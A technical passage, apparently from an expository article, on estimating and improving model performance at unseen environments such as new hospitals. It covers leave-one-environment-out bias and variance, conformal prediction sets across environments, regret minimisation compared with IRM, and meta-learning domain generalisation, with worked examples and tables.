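Pooling the predictions from all folds into a single AUC creates another downward bias. In the three-environment example, leaving out the environment with mean 5 lowers the prediction to 0.5, and leaving out the one with mean 0 raises it to 3, so the prediction is highest where the outcome is lowest. Austin, Pe'er and Korem studied this effect when leaving out single examples in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024). On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression scored 0.23 on average. A dummy model that always outputs the negative of the average training label scored a perfect 1.

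Austin and colleagues correct the bias by also removing a random training example with the opposite label each time. Someone with only three or four hospitals can't spare any for this, but they can avoid the bias by computing the AUC within each held-out hospital and averaging the results. The predictions ranked against one another then all come from the same model. An average of losses needs no correction, because the held-out formula above is exactly the expected regret of a model trained on $N-1$ environments.

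### Variance

For predictions about new hospitals, the sample size is the number of hospitals. Suppose a model's error rate averages 10 per cent at unseen hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between them. If the model is tested on 10,000 independent patches from each of four hospitals, sampling the patches adds an uncertainty of only 0.3 points at each hospital. The average over the four still has a standard error of 2.5 points because hospitals differ. Testing on 16 hospitals would halve that standard error, but using ten times as many patches from the same four would barely change it.

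*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) shows that cross-validation can make performance estimates much more reliable when test samples are limited. Holding out each hospital in turn similarly makes the best use of the available hospitals, but the result is still an average over only three or four of them.

The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a mean is $\bar L\pm t\,s/\sqrt N$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $N$ losses and $t$ is 12.7 for two environments, 4.30 for three and 3.18 for four. If the held-out error rates at four hospitals are 8, 10, 13 and 21 per cent, the interval is 13 ± 9 per cent. The tumour classifier from the first section had accuracies of 0.787 and 0.673 at two unseen hospitals, so the interval for its mean accuracy would be 0.73 ± 0.72.

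The formula gives an interval from −12 to 33 for the regrets of 9, 2.25 and 20.25, even though regret cannot be negative. It assumes independent, normally distributed values, and the regrets are neither. Any two of the three predictions share a training environment, and every environment is used for both training and testing. The errors before squaring (−3, −1.5 and 4.5) always add up to zero, so any two determine the third.

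If the environment means are normally distributed, $(N-1)\hat V/V$ has a chi-squared distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom, where $\hat V$ is the estimate of $V$. This gives an exact interval for the expected regret in a new environment. For the three environments, the 95 per cent interval runs from 2.5 to 369. The next table gives the same interval for other numbers of environments, as a multiple of the estimate $\hat V(N+1)/N$.

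| Training environments | Held-out average too high by | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.27 to 39.5 |
| 4 | 6.7% | 0.32 to 13.9 |
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.63 to 1.8 |

With so few environments, the bias hardly matters in comparison. Held-out error rates at real hospitals may vary less than the squared regrets in this example, but three or four hospitals are too few to estimate how much the rates vary.

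Theory for ordinary cross-validation offers little help with so few environments. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, prove that intervals based on the normal distribution become exact as the number of independent data points grows, even though the training sets overlap. One condition is that the learning algorithm is stable, meaning roughly that replacing one training point hardly changes the loss. If each environment counts as one data point, three environments are too few, and the algorithm is not stable, because the prediction moves between 0.5 and 3 depending on which environment is left out. Some other intervals are valid for finite samples, but in a ridge regression experiment by Bayle and colleagues, the narrowest of these was 91 times as wide as the widest of their own. Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-Source Cross-Validation*,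 derive variance estimates for the case where the folds are data sources, which allow more accurate confidence intervals.

The estimate may also not describe the particular model we trained. *Cross-validation* (de Benito Delgado, 2021) reviews a result by Bates and colleagues that, for a class of linear models, cross-validation approximates a different error from the one that usually matters in applications. We can see how this happens with the three environments. Let $m$ be the mean over the whole population of environments. The model that predicts 2 has an expected regret of $V+(2-m)^2$ in a new environment. With $V=7$, this is 7 if $m=2$ and 16 if $m=5$. The held-out regrets depend only on the differences between the three environments, so we can't use them to tell how far 2 is from $m$. The 9.33 is an average over all the sets of three environments we might have drawn.

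### The chance that the next environment is worse

An alternative to estimating average performance is to calculate the probability that a model will do worse at a new hospital than at any tested so far. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the environments must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one environment distribution are exchangeable.

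Take a fixed model, trained without any of the $m$ environments used for testing, and let $L_1,\dots,L_m$ be its losses there and $L_{m+1}$ its loss in the next environment. By exchangeability, each of the $m+1$ losses is equally likely to be the largest. The new one is therefore strictly larger than all the others with probability at most $1/(m+1)$, so

$$P\big(L_{m+1}\le \max(L_1,\dots,L_m)\big)\ \ge\ \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

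This is 75 per cent for three test environments, 90 per cent for nine and 95 per cent for 19. If ties cannot occur, the probability is exactly $m/(m+1)$, so no analysis can improve on it without further assumptions. The same argument works for regret, provided it is calculated the same way in every environment.

The 75 per cent is an average over all four draws, including the three environments already tested. If those three happened to be easy, the chance that the next is worse is higher than 25 per cent, and the three losses may not show this. There is also no limit on how much worse the next environment could be. The argument also requires a fixed model, so the environments used for testing can't be used for training. If a team has four hospitals and tests on three, the 75 per cent applies to a model trained on only one. In leave-one-environment-out, each loss belongs to a different model,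 so the argument does not apply directly. Guarantees for a model chosen from a class using the same environments need the bounds discussed in a later section.

### Prediction sets for a new environment

The same counting argument can provide a range for each individual prediction. Conformal prediction turns a model's single prediction into a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. In its simplest form, one trains a model on part of the data and computes its absolute errors on the rest. For a probability of 90%, the range then extends above and below each new prediction by roughly the 90th percentile of those errors. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) explains that, for a classifier, the set consists of all the labels whose scores fall within a threshold found in the same way.

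Standard conformal prediction assumes that new examples are exchangeable with the old ones, which fails at a new hospital. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that calibrating on pooled data from several sites is valid only for the mixture of sites in the sample. It constructs a single prediction set that is valid for each known source, for use when a patient's source is unknown, but a hospital outside those sources needs a different guarantee.

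In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) treat each environment as a distribution together with a number of examples. They assume that the environments are exchangeable and that the examples within each one are drawn independently from its distribution. They distinguish two kinds of coverage for a prediction set $C(x)$.

- **Hierarchical coverage.** For one random example from a new environment, $P(Y\in C(X))\ge 1-\alpha$.
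- **$(\alpha,\delta)$-coverage.** With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sets contain the true outcome for at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the examples in the new environment.

Suppose the prediction sets contain the true outcome for every patient at nine hospitals out of ten and for no patient at the tenth. They still have 90 per cent hierarchical coverage. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, $(\alpha,\delta)$-coverage rules this out, because at least 95 per cent of hospitals must each have 90 per cent of their patients covered.

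The leave-one-environment-out construction, which Duchi and colleagues call the multi-environment jackknife-minmax, works as follows for a numerical outcome and $m$ training environments.

1. For each environment $i$, train a model $f_{-i}$ on all the others.
2. Compute the absolute errors of $f_{-i}$ on the $n_i$ examples of environment $i$, and let $S_i$ be the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n_i+1)\rceil$-th smallest. This is an error size that $f_{-i}$ rarely exceeds in environment $i$.
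3. Let $q$ be the $\lceil(1-\delta)(m+1)\rceil$-th smallest of $S_1,\dots,S_m$.
4. For a new input $x$, return the interval from $\min_i f_{-i}(x)-q$ to $\max_i f_{-i}(x)+q$.

In the example with means 0, 1 and 5, suppose every outcome equals its environment's mean. The $S_i$ are then 3, 1.5 and 4.5. For $\delta=0.25$, step 3 selects the third smallest, 4.5. The three predictions are 3, 2.5 and 0.5, so the interval runs from −4 to 7.5. For $\delta=0.1$, step 3 requires the fourth smallest of only three numbers, so the interval is infinite. A finite interval requires $\delta\ge 1/(m+1)$, the same limit as for a fixed model.

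The proof supposes that the new environment's outcomes are known too. For every pair of environments, one could then train a model on the others and compare its errors in the two. An environment is "strange" if its errors are larger than those of nearly all the others in these comparisons. At most a fraction $\delta$ of environments can be strange, so by exchangeability the new environment is strange with probability at most $\delta$. Duchi and colleagues show that coverage can fail only if the new environment is strange.

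Step 4 takes the lowest and highest predictions. Using quantiles across the models instead gave shorter intervals, but these reached the required coverage only when $1-\delta$ was large.

Their split construction trains only one model. It divides the environments at random into two groups, trains on one, and computes the $S_i$ and their quantile on the other. With three environments, one might train on the environment with mean 0 and calibrate on the other two. The errors are 1 and 5, so the interval runs from −5 to 5, and $\delta$ cannot be below one third. This method avoids taking the minimum and maximum over models but leaves fewer environments for training and for calibration.

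Two experiments show when each construction works better. In the first, the environments are 15 electrodes that measure dopamine, each with about 20,000 observations of electrical current at 1,000 voltages. Duchi and colleagues trained ridge regressions on five random electrodes, tested on the other ten and repeated this 100 times. Both constructions had valid coverage, and the leave-one-environment-out intervals tended to be shorter. But for $\delta$ below 0.33, the methods could return the entire possible range of 0 to 2,000 nanomolar. For the split construction, this follows from the counting argument, because only two or three of the five electrodes are left for calibration.

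In the second experiment, the environments are 219 wildlife cameras with an average of 874 images each, and the task is to assign each image one of 57 species labels. The researchers trained on 50 cameras and tested on the other 169, repeating this 20 times. This time the split construction gave smaller sets. With 50 environments, enough remain for training after some are set aside, while the leave-one-environment-out set has to include every label that is plausible under any of 50 models.

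None of these guarantees is specific to a hospital's characteristics. A specific guarantee might promise 90 per cent coverage separately for each average patient age. Duchi and colleagues prove that, when the characteristic is continuous and nothing is assumed about the distributions, such a guarantee forces the intervals to be infinitely wide with probability at least $1-\delta$ in almost every environment. Their proof covers intervals whose width is the same for all examples in an environment.

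### Adding a few labels from the new environment

When $\delta$ is small, a single unusual training environment determines $q$, so prediction sets are often very wide. Duchi and colleagues reduce this problem with a few labelled examples from the new environment. They divide each environment's $S_i$ by a measure of error size in a small sample from that environment, take the quantile of these ratios, and multiply it by the same measure for the new environment. With 30 labelled observations per electrode or 20 labelled images per camera, the average set became smaller and coverage remained valid, though the gain for electrodes was small when $1-\alpha$ was close to 1.

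An earlier method, hierarchical conformal prediction, guarantees only hierarchical coverage and does not use labels from the new environment. It gives each of $K$ calibration environments a weight of $1/(K+1)$, shared among its examples' errors, and assigns the remaining $1/(K+1)$ to an infinite error that stands for the unseen environment. The interval's half-width is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of these weighted errors. With ten calibration environments, the infinite error has a weight of 9.1 per cent, so a 95 per cent interval is always infinite.

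*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to use the first few labelled examples from the new environment. The extended method uses half of them to adjust the predictor to that environment. The errors on the other half receive some of the weight that would otherwise go to the infinite error. Because the new environment's final size is still unknown, the method substitutes the size of a randomly chosen training environment and leaves that environment out of the calibration.

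In a simulation with 20 training environments of 21 examples each, the original method's 95 per cent intervals were infinitely wide. The extension's intervals were also infinitely wide with ten or fewer labelled examples. Their average width was 21.3 with 15 labelled examples and 15.8 with 20, where coverage was 95 per cent.

Mallick and colleagues also predicted the annual incomes of recent immigrants in California who worked full-time, using census areas as environments. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 20 areas for training and calibration and one new area. The original method's 90 per cent intervals were \$531,277 wide on average. The table gives the extension's results.

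| Labelled examples from the new area | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | \$523,195 |
| 5 | 97.0% | \$315,773 |
| 10 | 96.3% | \$247,714 |
| 15 | 95.0% | \$200,557 |
| 20 | 93.8% | \$174,906 |

Ordinary conformal prediction within the new area alone gave infinite intervals with fewer than 20 labelled examples, and an average width of \$211,223 with 20. Data from other areas therefore still helped, although an interval of \$174,906 is wide for an annual income. The extension's guarantee also requires an environment's size to be unrelated to its distribution, which is only approximately true of the census areas. This assumption could easily fail for hospitals, since large hospitals often treat more serious cases.

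## How can held-out regret be built into training?

Held-out regret can serve as a training penalty as well as a measure of a finished model. The penalty favours features on which a predictor trained in other environments does nearly as well as one trained in the held-out environment. Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020) call this method regret minimisation (RGM) in *Domain Extrapolation via Regret Minimization*, the first version of the paper that defined predictive regret. RGM changes one term of IRM.

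### From a constraint to a penalty

IRM requires one predictor $w$ to be optimal in every training environment, given the features $\phi$. In each environment, the loss of $w$ must therefore equal the lowest loss that any predictor on those features could reach. The gap between the two is never negative, so we can replace the constraint with a penalty by adding up the gaps and giving the sum a weight $\lambda$:

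$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_e L^e(w\circ\phi)+\lambda\sum_e\Big[L^e(w\circ\phi)-\min_{w'}L^e(w'\circ\phi)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is already a regret. Agarwal and Zhang point out that some later analyses restate IRM as minimising worst-case risk, although the original paper used regret.

The trouble is that $w$ has trained on environment $e$. A large neural network can often fit every training label, and then its loss is zero everywhere, every bracket is zero, and only the ordinary training loss is left. IRM has become ERM. Jin and colleagues therefore replace $w$ inside the bracket with $w_{-e}$, the predictor trained on all the other environments. With $w_e$ as the oracle predictor, the RGM objective is

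$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_e L^e(w\circ\phi)+\lambda\sum_e\Big[L^e(w_{-e}\circ\phi)-L^e(w_e\circ\phi)\Big].$$

The main predictor $w$ now appears only in the ordinary loss. The penalty depends on $\phi$ alone, because $\phi$ determines both auxiliary predictors. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ERM.

RGM also measures the gap differently from the commonly used version of IRM, which does not train a second predictor. That version penalises the squared size of the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to $w$, since the gradient is zero at an optimum. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) attributes some of IRM's known failures to this penalty, which relies heavily on the assumption that the predictor is linear. RGM compares two losses directly, so its predictors can be small neural networks.

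### One training step

Retraining $w_{-e}$ and $w_e$ to their optima after every change in $\phi$ would be very slow. Jin and colleagues instead train everything at once, in small steps:

1. Pick an environment $e$ at random, draw a minibatch $B^e$ from it and a second minibatch $B^{-e}$ from the other environments.
2. Compute the features of both minibatches.
3. Compute the loss of the main predictor $w$ on both. Its gradient updates $w$ and $\phi$.
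4. Compute the loss of $w_{-e}$ on $B^{-e}$. Its gradient updates $w_{-e}$ but not $\phi$.
5. Compute the loss of $w_{-e}$ on $B^e$. Its gradient updates $\phi$ but not $w_{-e}$, which would otherwise be learning from the environment it is supposed to be without.
6. Compute the loss of the oracle $w_e$ on $B^e$. Its gradient updates $w_e$ so as to lower this loss, and updates $\phi$ so as to raise it.

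The opposite directions in step 6 come from the minus sign in front of the oracle's loss. A gradient reversal layer between $\phi$ and $w_e$ implements both directions in a single backward pass. It leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. If the gradients for one weight in $\phi$ are 0.2 from the main loss, 0.5 from the left-out predictor and 0.3 from the oracle, then with $\lambda=0.5$ the combined gradient is $0.2+0.5\times0.5-0.5\times0.3=0.3$.

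With $n$ environments there are $n$ left-out predictors and $n$ oracles, so four hospitals need eight auxiliary predictors as well as the main one. Only $\phi$ and $w$ are used after training. The extra computation is small because the predictors are much simpler than the feature extractor and all share the same features. RGM needs only one training run, whereas the leave-one-environment-out procedure needs one for each hospital. But each step updates only one pair of auxiliary predictors. With many environments, each pair goes many steps without an update while $\phi$ keeps changing, so the regret used in the penalty may be far from the regret at the optimum.

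Jin and colleagues describe training as the search for a stationary point of a game with several players, in which $\phi$ and $w$ are optimised with the auxiliary predictors held fixed. This ignores how changing $\phi$ changes which auxiliary predictors are optimal. The omission is harmless for the oracle, because $w_e$ minimises the loss in $e$, so a small change in $w_e$ has no first-order effect on that loss. The left-out predictor $w_{-e}$ minimises a different loss, so a small change in it can raise or lower the loss in $e$, and step 5 leaves out this effect. *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors* (Xu and Jaakkola, 2021) includes the missing gradient in a related objective called transfer risk.

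### Why the ordinary loss has to stay

A representation that discards everything has zero regret, so the objective also needs the ordinary loss. The balance between the two terms determines which features the representation keeps. A small example from *Predict then Interpolate* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2021) lets us calculate that balance.

The label $y$ is 0 or 1, each half the time. A stable feature $x_1$ differs from $y$ in 20 per cent of cases in every environment. An unstable feature $x_2$ always equals $y$ in environment 1 and differs from it in 10 per cent of cases in environment 2. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, and a predictor can be any function of the features. The table shows the losses summed over the two environments.

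| Features kept | Loss of main predictor | Loss of left-out predictors | Loss of oracles | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.086 | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.045 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.095 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.020 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0 |
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

Among these four representations, using both features gives the lowest RGM objective when $\lambda$ is below 0.37, using $x_2$ alone does so when $\lambda$ is between 0.37 and 11.25, and using $x_1$ alone does so above 11.25. A moderate penalty therefore removes the stable feature, $x_1$, and keeps the unstable one, $x_2$. If $x_2$ is unrelated to $y$ at deployment, the squared error is 0.37 with both features, 0.45 with $x_2$ alone and 0.16 with $x_1$ alone, so a moderate penalty gives a larger error than no penalty.

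The threshold is high because $x_2$ is a good predictor in both training environments, and its reliability changes only a little between them. If the environments differed more, a smaller $\lambda$ would be enough. Jin and colleagues tried values of 0.01 and 0.1 on molecules and proteins. Their data and losses differ too much from those in our example to compare these values directly with 11.25, but the example shows that a small penalty may leave an unstable feature in place. If we measure loss by error rate, no value of $\lambda$ helps, because guessing $x_2$ is then optimal in both environments whenever $x_2$ is available, so the regret is zero in every row.

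In the table, going from $x_2$ to $x_1$ raises the left-out predictors' loss from 0.110 to 0.320. Regret drops to zero only because the oracles' loss rises by even more. In this example, then, RGM selects the stable feature by making the oracles worse, and it could end up with no features at all in the same way. The ordinary loss distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.320 with $x_1$ and 0.500 with no features. A method that minimised only the left-out loss would choose $x_2$.

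### Is zero regret a stricter condition than IRM's?

Jin and colleagues argue that their condition is stricter than IRM's, and prove for two environments that every representation with zero regret also satisfies IRM's constraint. In that case, $w_{-1}$ is a predictor trained on environment 2. If it has zero regret in environment 1, its loss there equals the oracle's, so it is optimal in both environments, as IRM requires. Because the two losses being compared come from the same environment, regret can be zero even if prediction is much harder in one hospital than in the other.

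Their proof stops at two environments, but the result holds for any number. Let $w$ minimise the total loss over all environments for a given $\phi$. Its total is no higher than that of $w_{-e}$. But over the environments other than $e$, the predictor $w_{-e}$ has the lowest possible total. Any advantage of $w$ must therefore come from $e$ itself, so $L^e(w\circ\phi)\le L^e(w_{-e}\circ\phi)$. Subtracting the oracle's loss from both sides gives

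$$L^e(w\circ\phi)-L^e(w_e\circ\phi)\ \le\ \mathrm{Reg}^e(\phi).$$

The left side is the gap in IRM's constraint, so the gap is no larger than the regret, and it is zero if the regret is zero in every environment. For example, the three environments with means 0, 1 and 5 have gaps of 4, 1 and 9 and held-out regrets of 9, 2.25 and 20.25. The argument assumes exact minimisers and the same environment weights in both sums, and minibatch training guarantees neither. It also does not show that zero regret in training implies low regret in a new environment, whether there are two training environments or 20.

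The reverse inclusion almost holds. If a predictor is optimal in every environment, it also minimises the total loss over any $n-1$ of them, so it is a valid choice of $w_{-e}$ and has zero regret. When only one predictor minimises that loss, as in linear regression with enough data and no redundant features, the two conditions are satisfied by exactly the same representations. They can differ only when several predictors fit the other environments equally well but perform differently on the one left out.

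The counterexample that Jin and colleagues use, in which one environment is a translation of the other, depends on such ties. In a simple version, a single feature at hospital A is 0 for normal tissue and 1 for a tumour. The scanner at hospital B adds 10, so the values there are 10 and 11. A flexible predictor can classify all four values correctly, so the feature satisfies IRM's constraint unchanged. If we train on hospital A alone, one possible predictor classifies every value above 0.5 as a tumour. It is perfect at A, but it labels every patient at B as having a tumour, so its regret there is 0.5 if half of them have one. Another predictor is just as good at A and happens to be correct at B, where its regret is zero.

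To exclude the raw feature here, we have to require zero regret for every predictor that is optimal on the other environments. A training run finds only one of them, and which one depends on the network and the optimiser. In this example, it seems more likely to find a simple threshold. The penalty would then be positive and push $\phi$ towards subtracting the 10 at hospital B. After that subtraction, any predictor that is perfect at A is also perfect at B. So with flexible predictors, part of RGM's advantage over IRM comes from the kinds of function that networks tend to learn.

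In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) score a representation by its loss in a target environment, using whichever predictor does worst there among those that are optimal in the source environment. They average this loss over pairs of source and target. They assume that the best prediction for a given input is the same in every environment, and that the same set of best predictions occurs in every environment. Under these assumptions, they prove that a representation is optimal exactly when it keeps the information needed to predict the label and its features take the same set of possible values in every environment. The raw feature in the scanner example meets only the first condition, since its values are 0 and 1 at one hospital and 10 and 11 at the other.

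The assumption about best predictions is strong. It excludes Bao and colleagues' example, where the best probability to assign after seeing $x_1$ and $x_2$ depends on the environment. Even under this assumption, Ruan and colleagues prove a negative result for any representation chosen without knowledge of the target. For every target outside the range of the source data on which such a representation beats a constant one, there are many on which it does worse. They suggest this is one reason domain generalisation methods have struggled to beat ERM.

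### When the features reveal the environment

Jin and colleagues have another argument against IRM that does not require zero training loss. Suppose the input determines the environment, as with molecules, where the scaffold is part of the molecule. Suppose also that $\phi$ keeps all the input's information about the label, so that the label has the same distribution given $\phi(x)$ as given $x$. Then the best ERM predictor on $\phi$ automatically satisfies IRM's constraint.

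An unrestricted predictor can choose its output separately for each value of the features. Since the features contain all the available information about the label, including any that the environment provides, the best output for each value is the same in every environment. Environments differ only in how often each value occurs, so a predictor that gives the best output for every value cannot be improved by refitting it to one environment.

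The same reasoning applies to any $\phi$ that reveals the environment, even if it keeps no other information. In the pneumonia study, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from one hospital system and 1.2 per cent of those from the other showed pneumonia. If the only feature is the name of the hospital system, a predictor that outputs 0.342 for the first and 0.012 for the second is optimal in both, given that feature. It therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, even though it has learned nothing about how pneumonia looks on an X-ray.

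Held-out regret can detect this. If a predictor trained only on the first system also outputs 0.342 for the second, its regret there in squared error is $(0.342-0.012)^2\approx0.11$. The regret again depends on which predictor training finds, because the first system's data does not contain the second system's name and so does not determine the output for it.

According to Jin and colleagues, IRM can therefore find a different solution from ERM only if $\phi$ maps some different inputs to the same representation. This rules out using the raw input as the representation, which one earlier variant of IRM did. It also conflicts with a common recommendation that neural networks on molecular graphs combine information from neighbouring atoms so that different molecules never get the same features.

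The result requires a predictor that can treat each feature value separately, and Jin and colleagues leave restricted predictors to future work. The restriction matters because, if the environment's name were a third input in Arjovsky's example, a flexible predictor could satisfy IRM's constraint by changing its weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ to suit the environment, but a linear one could not.

### The feature extractor has seen every environment

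RGM trains $w_{-e}$ without data from environment $e$, but it trains $\phi$ on data from every environment. Bao and colleagues object to IRM on the same grounds, and they list RGM in the same line of work. In their extreme case, the feature extractor is powerful enough to output the label of every training example. The representation then counts as invariant, even if $\phi$ computes those labels from unstable features.

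The objection applies equally to RGM. If $\phi$ outputs the label, a predictor trained on the other environments learns to copy it and makes no mistakes in $e$, and neither does the oracle. Both the ordinary loss and the regret are then zero, the lowest value the objective can take when losses cannot be negative and the auxiliary predictors are exact minimisers. Jin and colleagues present RGM as avoiding collapse when strong predictors fit all the training data. That is correct for a strong $w$ on limited features, but a strong $\phi$ can still cause collapse.

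Whether gradient training reaches such a solution is an empirical question. In a synthetic task with rotated shapes, Jin and colleagues found that RGM still predicted an unseen rotation better than IRM when training error was zero. This is evidence that RGM need not collapse in practice, but the task had only two input features and the networks were small.

Bao and colleagues avoid the problem by training a whole classifier, features included, on one environment at a time. They then split the examples in each other environment by whether it classifies them correctly. In their example, the classifier from environment 1 relies entirely on $x_2$. In environment 2, $x_2$ equals the label in every example it gets right and is the opposite of the label in every example it gets wrong. Using $x_2$ therefore doesn't help a final model that minimises the worst loss over these groups, so the model uses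 only $x_1$, and there is no $\lambda$ to tune. With perfect knowledge of each environment, this method succeeds, whereas RGM needs a penalty weight above 11.25. However, the guarantee covers an idealised setting, and in real data some mistakes come from noisy labels or too little training rather than from unstable features.

### Environments with one example each

Most molecular scaffolds occur in only one molecule, which is too little data to train an oracle. Such small environments are also a problem for IRM, which is based on the condition that the label is independent of the environment given the features. If every scaffold identifies one molecule, features that keep all the information about the molecule satisfy this condition. Methods that match the distribution of features across environments, separately for each label, have the opposite problem. When each environment consists of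 one molecule, they force all molecules with the same label to have the same features.

Merging the scaffolds into two coarse environments reduces the number of auxiliary predictors RGM needs from thousands to four, but the penalty no longer reflects the differences between individual scaffolds. Jin and colleagues' remedy, which the October 2020 revision of their paper calls structured regret minimisation (SRGM), keeps the two coarse environments and adds an altered copy of each, in which the features carry less information about the scaffold.

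To make the copies, they train a scaffold classifier $g$ that predicts a molecule's scaffold $s(x)$ from its features. There are too many scaffolds for an ordinary classifier with one output for each. For every molecule in a minibatch $B$, the classifier instead has to pick out the right scaffold from among the scaffolds of the whole minibatch. Since a scaffold is itself a molecular graph, $\phi$ can compute its features too. The classifier $g$ turns the features of molecule $i$ into a vector $u_i$, and the features of molecule $k$'s scaffold into a vector $v_k$. The probability that it matches molecule $i$ to the right scaffold is

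$$\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{k\in B}e^{u_i\cdot v_k}},$$

and the classifier's loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. For proteins, the environments are 1,823 superfamilies, which are groups with a common evolutionary origin, and an ordinary classifier is enough.

The alteration is one step in feature space in the direction that raises the scaffold classifier's loss fastest:

$$\delta(x)=\alpha\,\nabla_z\,\ell\big(s(x),g(z)\big)\Big|_{z=\phi(x)}.$$

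Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose there are two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two scaffolds, and the classifier gives scaffold A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2z_1})$. A molecule with scaffold A and features $(1.1,\ 0.5)$ gets a probability of 0.90. The gradient of the classifier's loss is $(-0.2,\ 0)$, so with $\alpha=5$ the altered features are $(0.1,\ 0.5)$ and the probability falls to 0.55, which is close to chance. A toxicity predictor that uses only $z_2$ gives the same prediction as before, but one that relies on $z_1$ may not.

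The altered copy of a coarse environment contains the same molecules with the same labels, but with features $\phi(x)+\delta(x)$. The left-out predictor $w_{-e}$, which trains only on unaltered molecules from the other coarse environment, has to predict both versions. Each version has its own oracle, so there are now six auxiliary predictors in all. Write $L_g(g\circ\phi)$ for the loss of the scaffold classifier and $\lambda_g$ for its weight. The full SRGM objective is

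$$\min_{\phi,\,w,\,g}\ \sum_e L^e(w\circ\phi)+\lambda_g L_g(g\circ\phi)+\lambda\sum_{e\in\{0,1\}}\Big[\mathrm{Reg}^e(\phi)+\mathrm{Reg}^e(\phi+\delta)\Big].$$

A training step follows the same order as before, except that it computes the classifier's loss and the alteration $\delta$ just after drawing the minibatches. Unlike in ordinary data augmentation, the main predictor $w$ never trains on the altered features. The gradient treats $\delta$ as a constant, although $\delta$ depends on $\phi$ and $g$. Jin and colleagues found that including this dependence did not improve their results.

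The objective's second term trains $\phi$ to help the classifier, and so to keep information about the scaffold. This looks odd in a method meant to generalise across scaffolds, but the classifier has to work for $\delta$ to correspond to a real change of scaffold. When Jin and colleagues stopped the classifier's loss from updating $\phi$, the results were generally worse. SRGM thus retains scaffold information in the features and relies on the regret terms to limit its influence on predictions. IRM's constraint would not limit that influence if the predictor were flexible, because it then restricts nothing when the features reveal the environment.

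It is less clear how well an altered feature vector imitates a new scaffold. The step follows the gradient at a single point, and the resulting features may not belong to any real molecule. The step also covers only the differences that help the classifier tell known scaffolds apart, whereas a new scaffold may differ in other ways. The propositions about RGM and IRM do not address these limitations, and the evidence for $\delta$ is experimental.

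The choice of coarse environments also matters, and Jin and colleagues based theirs on the shift they expected. In the first version of the paper, three of the molecular datasets had training molecules with weights below 400 and test molecules with weights above 500. One coarse environment contained the training molecules with weights between 350 and 400, and the other contained the rest, so the split imitated the shift from lighter to heavier molecules. For proteins, one coarse environment contained all the superfamilies with fewer than ten members, because the validation set consisted mostly of small superfamilies. This is a sensible use of prior knowledge, but it requires knowing how the deployment environment will differ.

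Later work tries to learn the environments instead. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) describes each possible environment by a parameter, such as an angle of rotation, an image style or the strength of a correlation, and learns a probability distribution over that parameter, which it uses to select environments during training. The user no longer has to list the environments, but still has to say which parameter distinguishes them. That is easy for rotated images, but scaffolds differ in the arrangement of their atoms, so no single parameter is an obvious choice.

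## Which other training methods hold out environments?

RGM compares predictors trained with and without each environment. Other methods hold an environment out for only one gradient step, or train on a single environment and test on the rest. None of them subtracts an oracle's loss, and that subtraction matters most when a method focuses on the worst environment.

### A virtual step on some environments, a test on the others

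Many of these methods come from meta-learning, which trains a model on many small learning problems called episodes. In domain generalisation, each episode simulates a move to a new environment. Gholamzadeh Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024) warn in their survey, *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, that this requires a wide variety of episodes. A team with three or four hospitals may not have that variety.

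The best-known method is meta-learning domain generalisation (MLDG), which Li, Yang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Generalize*. Here $\theta$ denotes all the model's parameters, including those of the feature extractor. One training step runs as follows.

1. Split the training environments at random into two parts, for instance hospitals A, B and C in one part and D in the other.
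2. Compute the average loss $F(\theta)$ over the first part, and its gradient.
3. Take a virtual step to $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
4. Compute the average loss $G(\theta')$ over the second part.
5. Return to $\theta$ and update it with the gradient of $F(\theta)+\lambda G(\theta')$.

The objective for one split is therefore

$$\min_\theta\ F(\theta)+\lambda\,G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big).$$

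It is low if a step that lowers the loss at A, B and C also leaves the loss at D low. The gradient in step 5 passes through the virtual step, so it includes second derivatives of $F$. After training, the model is used with the parameters $\theta$, without a further step on the new environment.

For a small $\alpha$, a first-order Taylor expansion of $G$ around $\theta$ gives

$$F(\theta)+\lambda G(\theta)-\lambda\alpha\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta).$$

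Minimising the first two terms is ordinary training on both parts. The third is the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in similar directions and negative when they conflict. MLDG thus favours parameters at which the same small change would lower the loss in both parts.

Li and colleagues tested whether the virtual step matters by setting $\alpha=0$, which leaves only the sum of the two losses. On a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this removed about three quarters of MLDG's gain over pooled training. They also replaced the dot product with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ignores the gradients' lengths. On the same images, that version did better than pooled training but worse than the original MLDG.

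### An example with two parameters

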